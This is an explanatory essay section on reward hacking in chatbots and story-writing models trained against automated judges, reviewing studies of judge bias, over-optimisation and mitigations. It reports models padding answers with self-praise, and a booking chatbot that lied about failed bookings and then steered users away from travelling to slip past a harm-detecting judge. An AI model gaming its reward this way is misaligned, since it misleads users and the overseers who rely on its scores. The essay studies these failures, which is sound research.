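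Users might be biased towards long answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good, and a chatbot trained on their approval can learn to produce whatever the bias favours.

In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score, learned to add explanations and praise of its own work. These additions averaged 417 in length, against 58 for a similar model whose judge compared two texts at a time. The first model's responses were also longer overall, at 1,872 compared with 1,292.

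Automated scores for writing often differ from human readers' judgments, which leaves room for chatbots to exploit them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's scores for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities tested. On several of them, including originality, it gave every machine-written story a perfect score. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that a widely used scoring method picked the preferred story 94% of the time when machines had written both, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one of them. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), conventional reward models did about as well as guessing when they compared 1,800 pairs of texts that differed in subjective quality but not in plain errors.

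The question a judge is asked can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that trained judges could pass a basic check when asked which of two stories was better, but all of them failed it when asked which was more *creative*. One preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. The paper also tested whether judges come to favour predictable writing as the writers they train drift towards it, and found almost no sign of this.

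These comparisons used texts that nobody had optimised against the judge. *CogEvol* (2026) measured the gap for the reward used in training, but on interactive learning pages rather than prose. On 128 pages that people had also rated, the average reward was 0.54 and the average human rating was 0.25, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training responds only to differences between pages, so the excess does harm only if some pages get more of it than others, as attractive pages would if the judge gave too much weight to appearance.

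Other results are more encouraging. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), small models trained on a language model's judgments produced writing rated excellent between 92% and 97% of the time, depending on the evaluation, and generally did better than models trained on a conventional reward model. *LitBench* (2025) trained judges to prefer the Reddit story with more upvotes in each pair, and a test with people found that the judges' performance carried over to new machine-written stories. But upvotes may reflect things other than quality, and judging new stories is much easier than judging stories from a model trained for weeks to score well with that judge.

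### Better judges, more judges and earlier stopping

One response is to improve the judge. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models had roughly the same α but a smaller β. In the worked example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 6.4 and raise its height from 1.79 to 2.24. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

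A judge that agrees with people more often is not always better to train on, though. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with two kinds of judge, one that reasoned before giving a verdict and one that answered at once. A larger gold judge provided both the judges' training labels and the final ratings. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but the models trained with the quick judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

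In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the writer's stories from its peak to its later ones about 85% of the time. The writer trained by the matching quick judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse result. A smaller follow-up with a different final judge was inconclusive. Making the judge larger helped more consistently, at least for the quick judges, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

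Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models, or relying on their more pessimistic estimates, reduced over-optimisation. But if three judges each give 0.3 points too many for self-praise, their average is also 0.3 points too high. Such shared errors are a concern because models trained on similar data tend to have similar preferences.

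Williams and colleagues also used a second judge to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the judge was less likely to flag. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop harmful encouragement, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

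Researchers can also limit how far the model moves from its starting point, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that this worked about as well as stopping early, since the model ended up at a lower point on the same curve of true quality against divergence. They warn that the result may depend on the details of training. The story writer would not have lost its 300 points if training had stopped at the peak, but finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used for training, which for enjoyment means asking people again. The formula from Aouad and colleagues offers a rough guide that doesn't require a better judge, since it implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

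Collecting fresh judgements as the model changes could raise the curve itself. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that the true score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

In the worked example, using two stages instead of one would raise the score at a distance of 4.5 from 1.79 to 3.03. This untested prediction assumes that each new reward model would be as good as the first. *POLARIS* (2026) tries to avoid needing new reward models by having a strong general-purpose language model score each story against a detailed rubric, which includes marks for avoiding clichés. That judge doesn't go out of date in the same way, but any bias it has stays the same throughout training.

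After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to the judgment of testers who spend time with a model before its release. It said it would block a release over their concerns even if users' ratings looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also added tests for flattery, which should catch that fault if it returns. But if users enjoy some other behavior at first and regret it later, the only warning before release may again be a tester's feeling that something is wrong.
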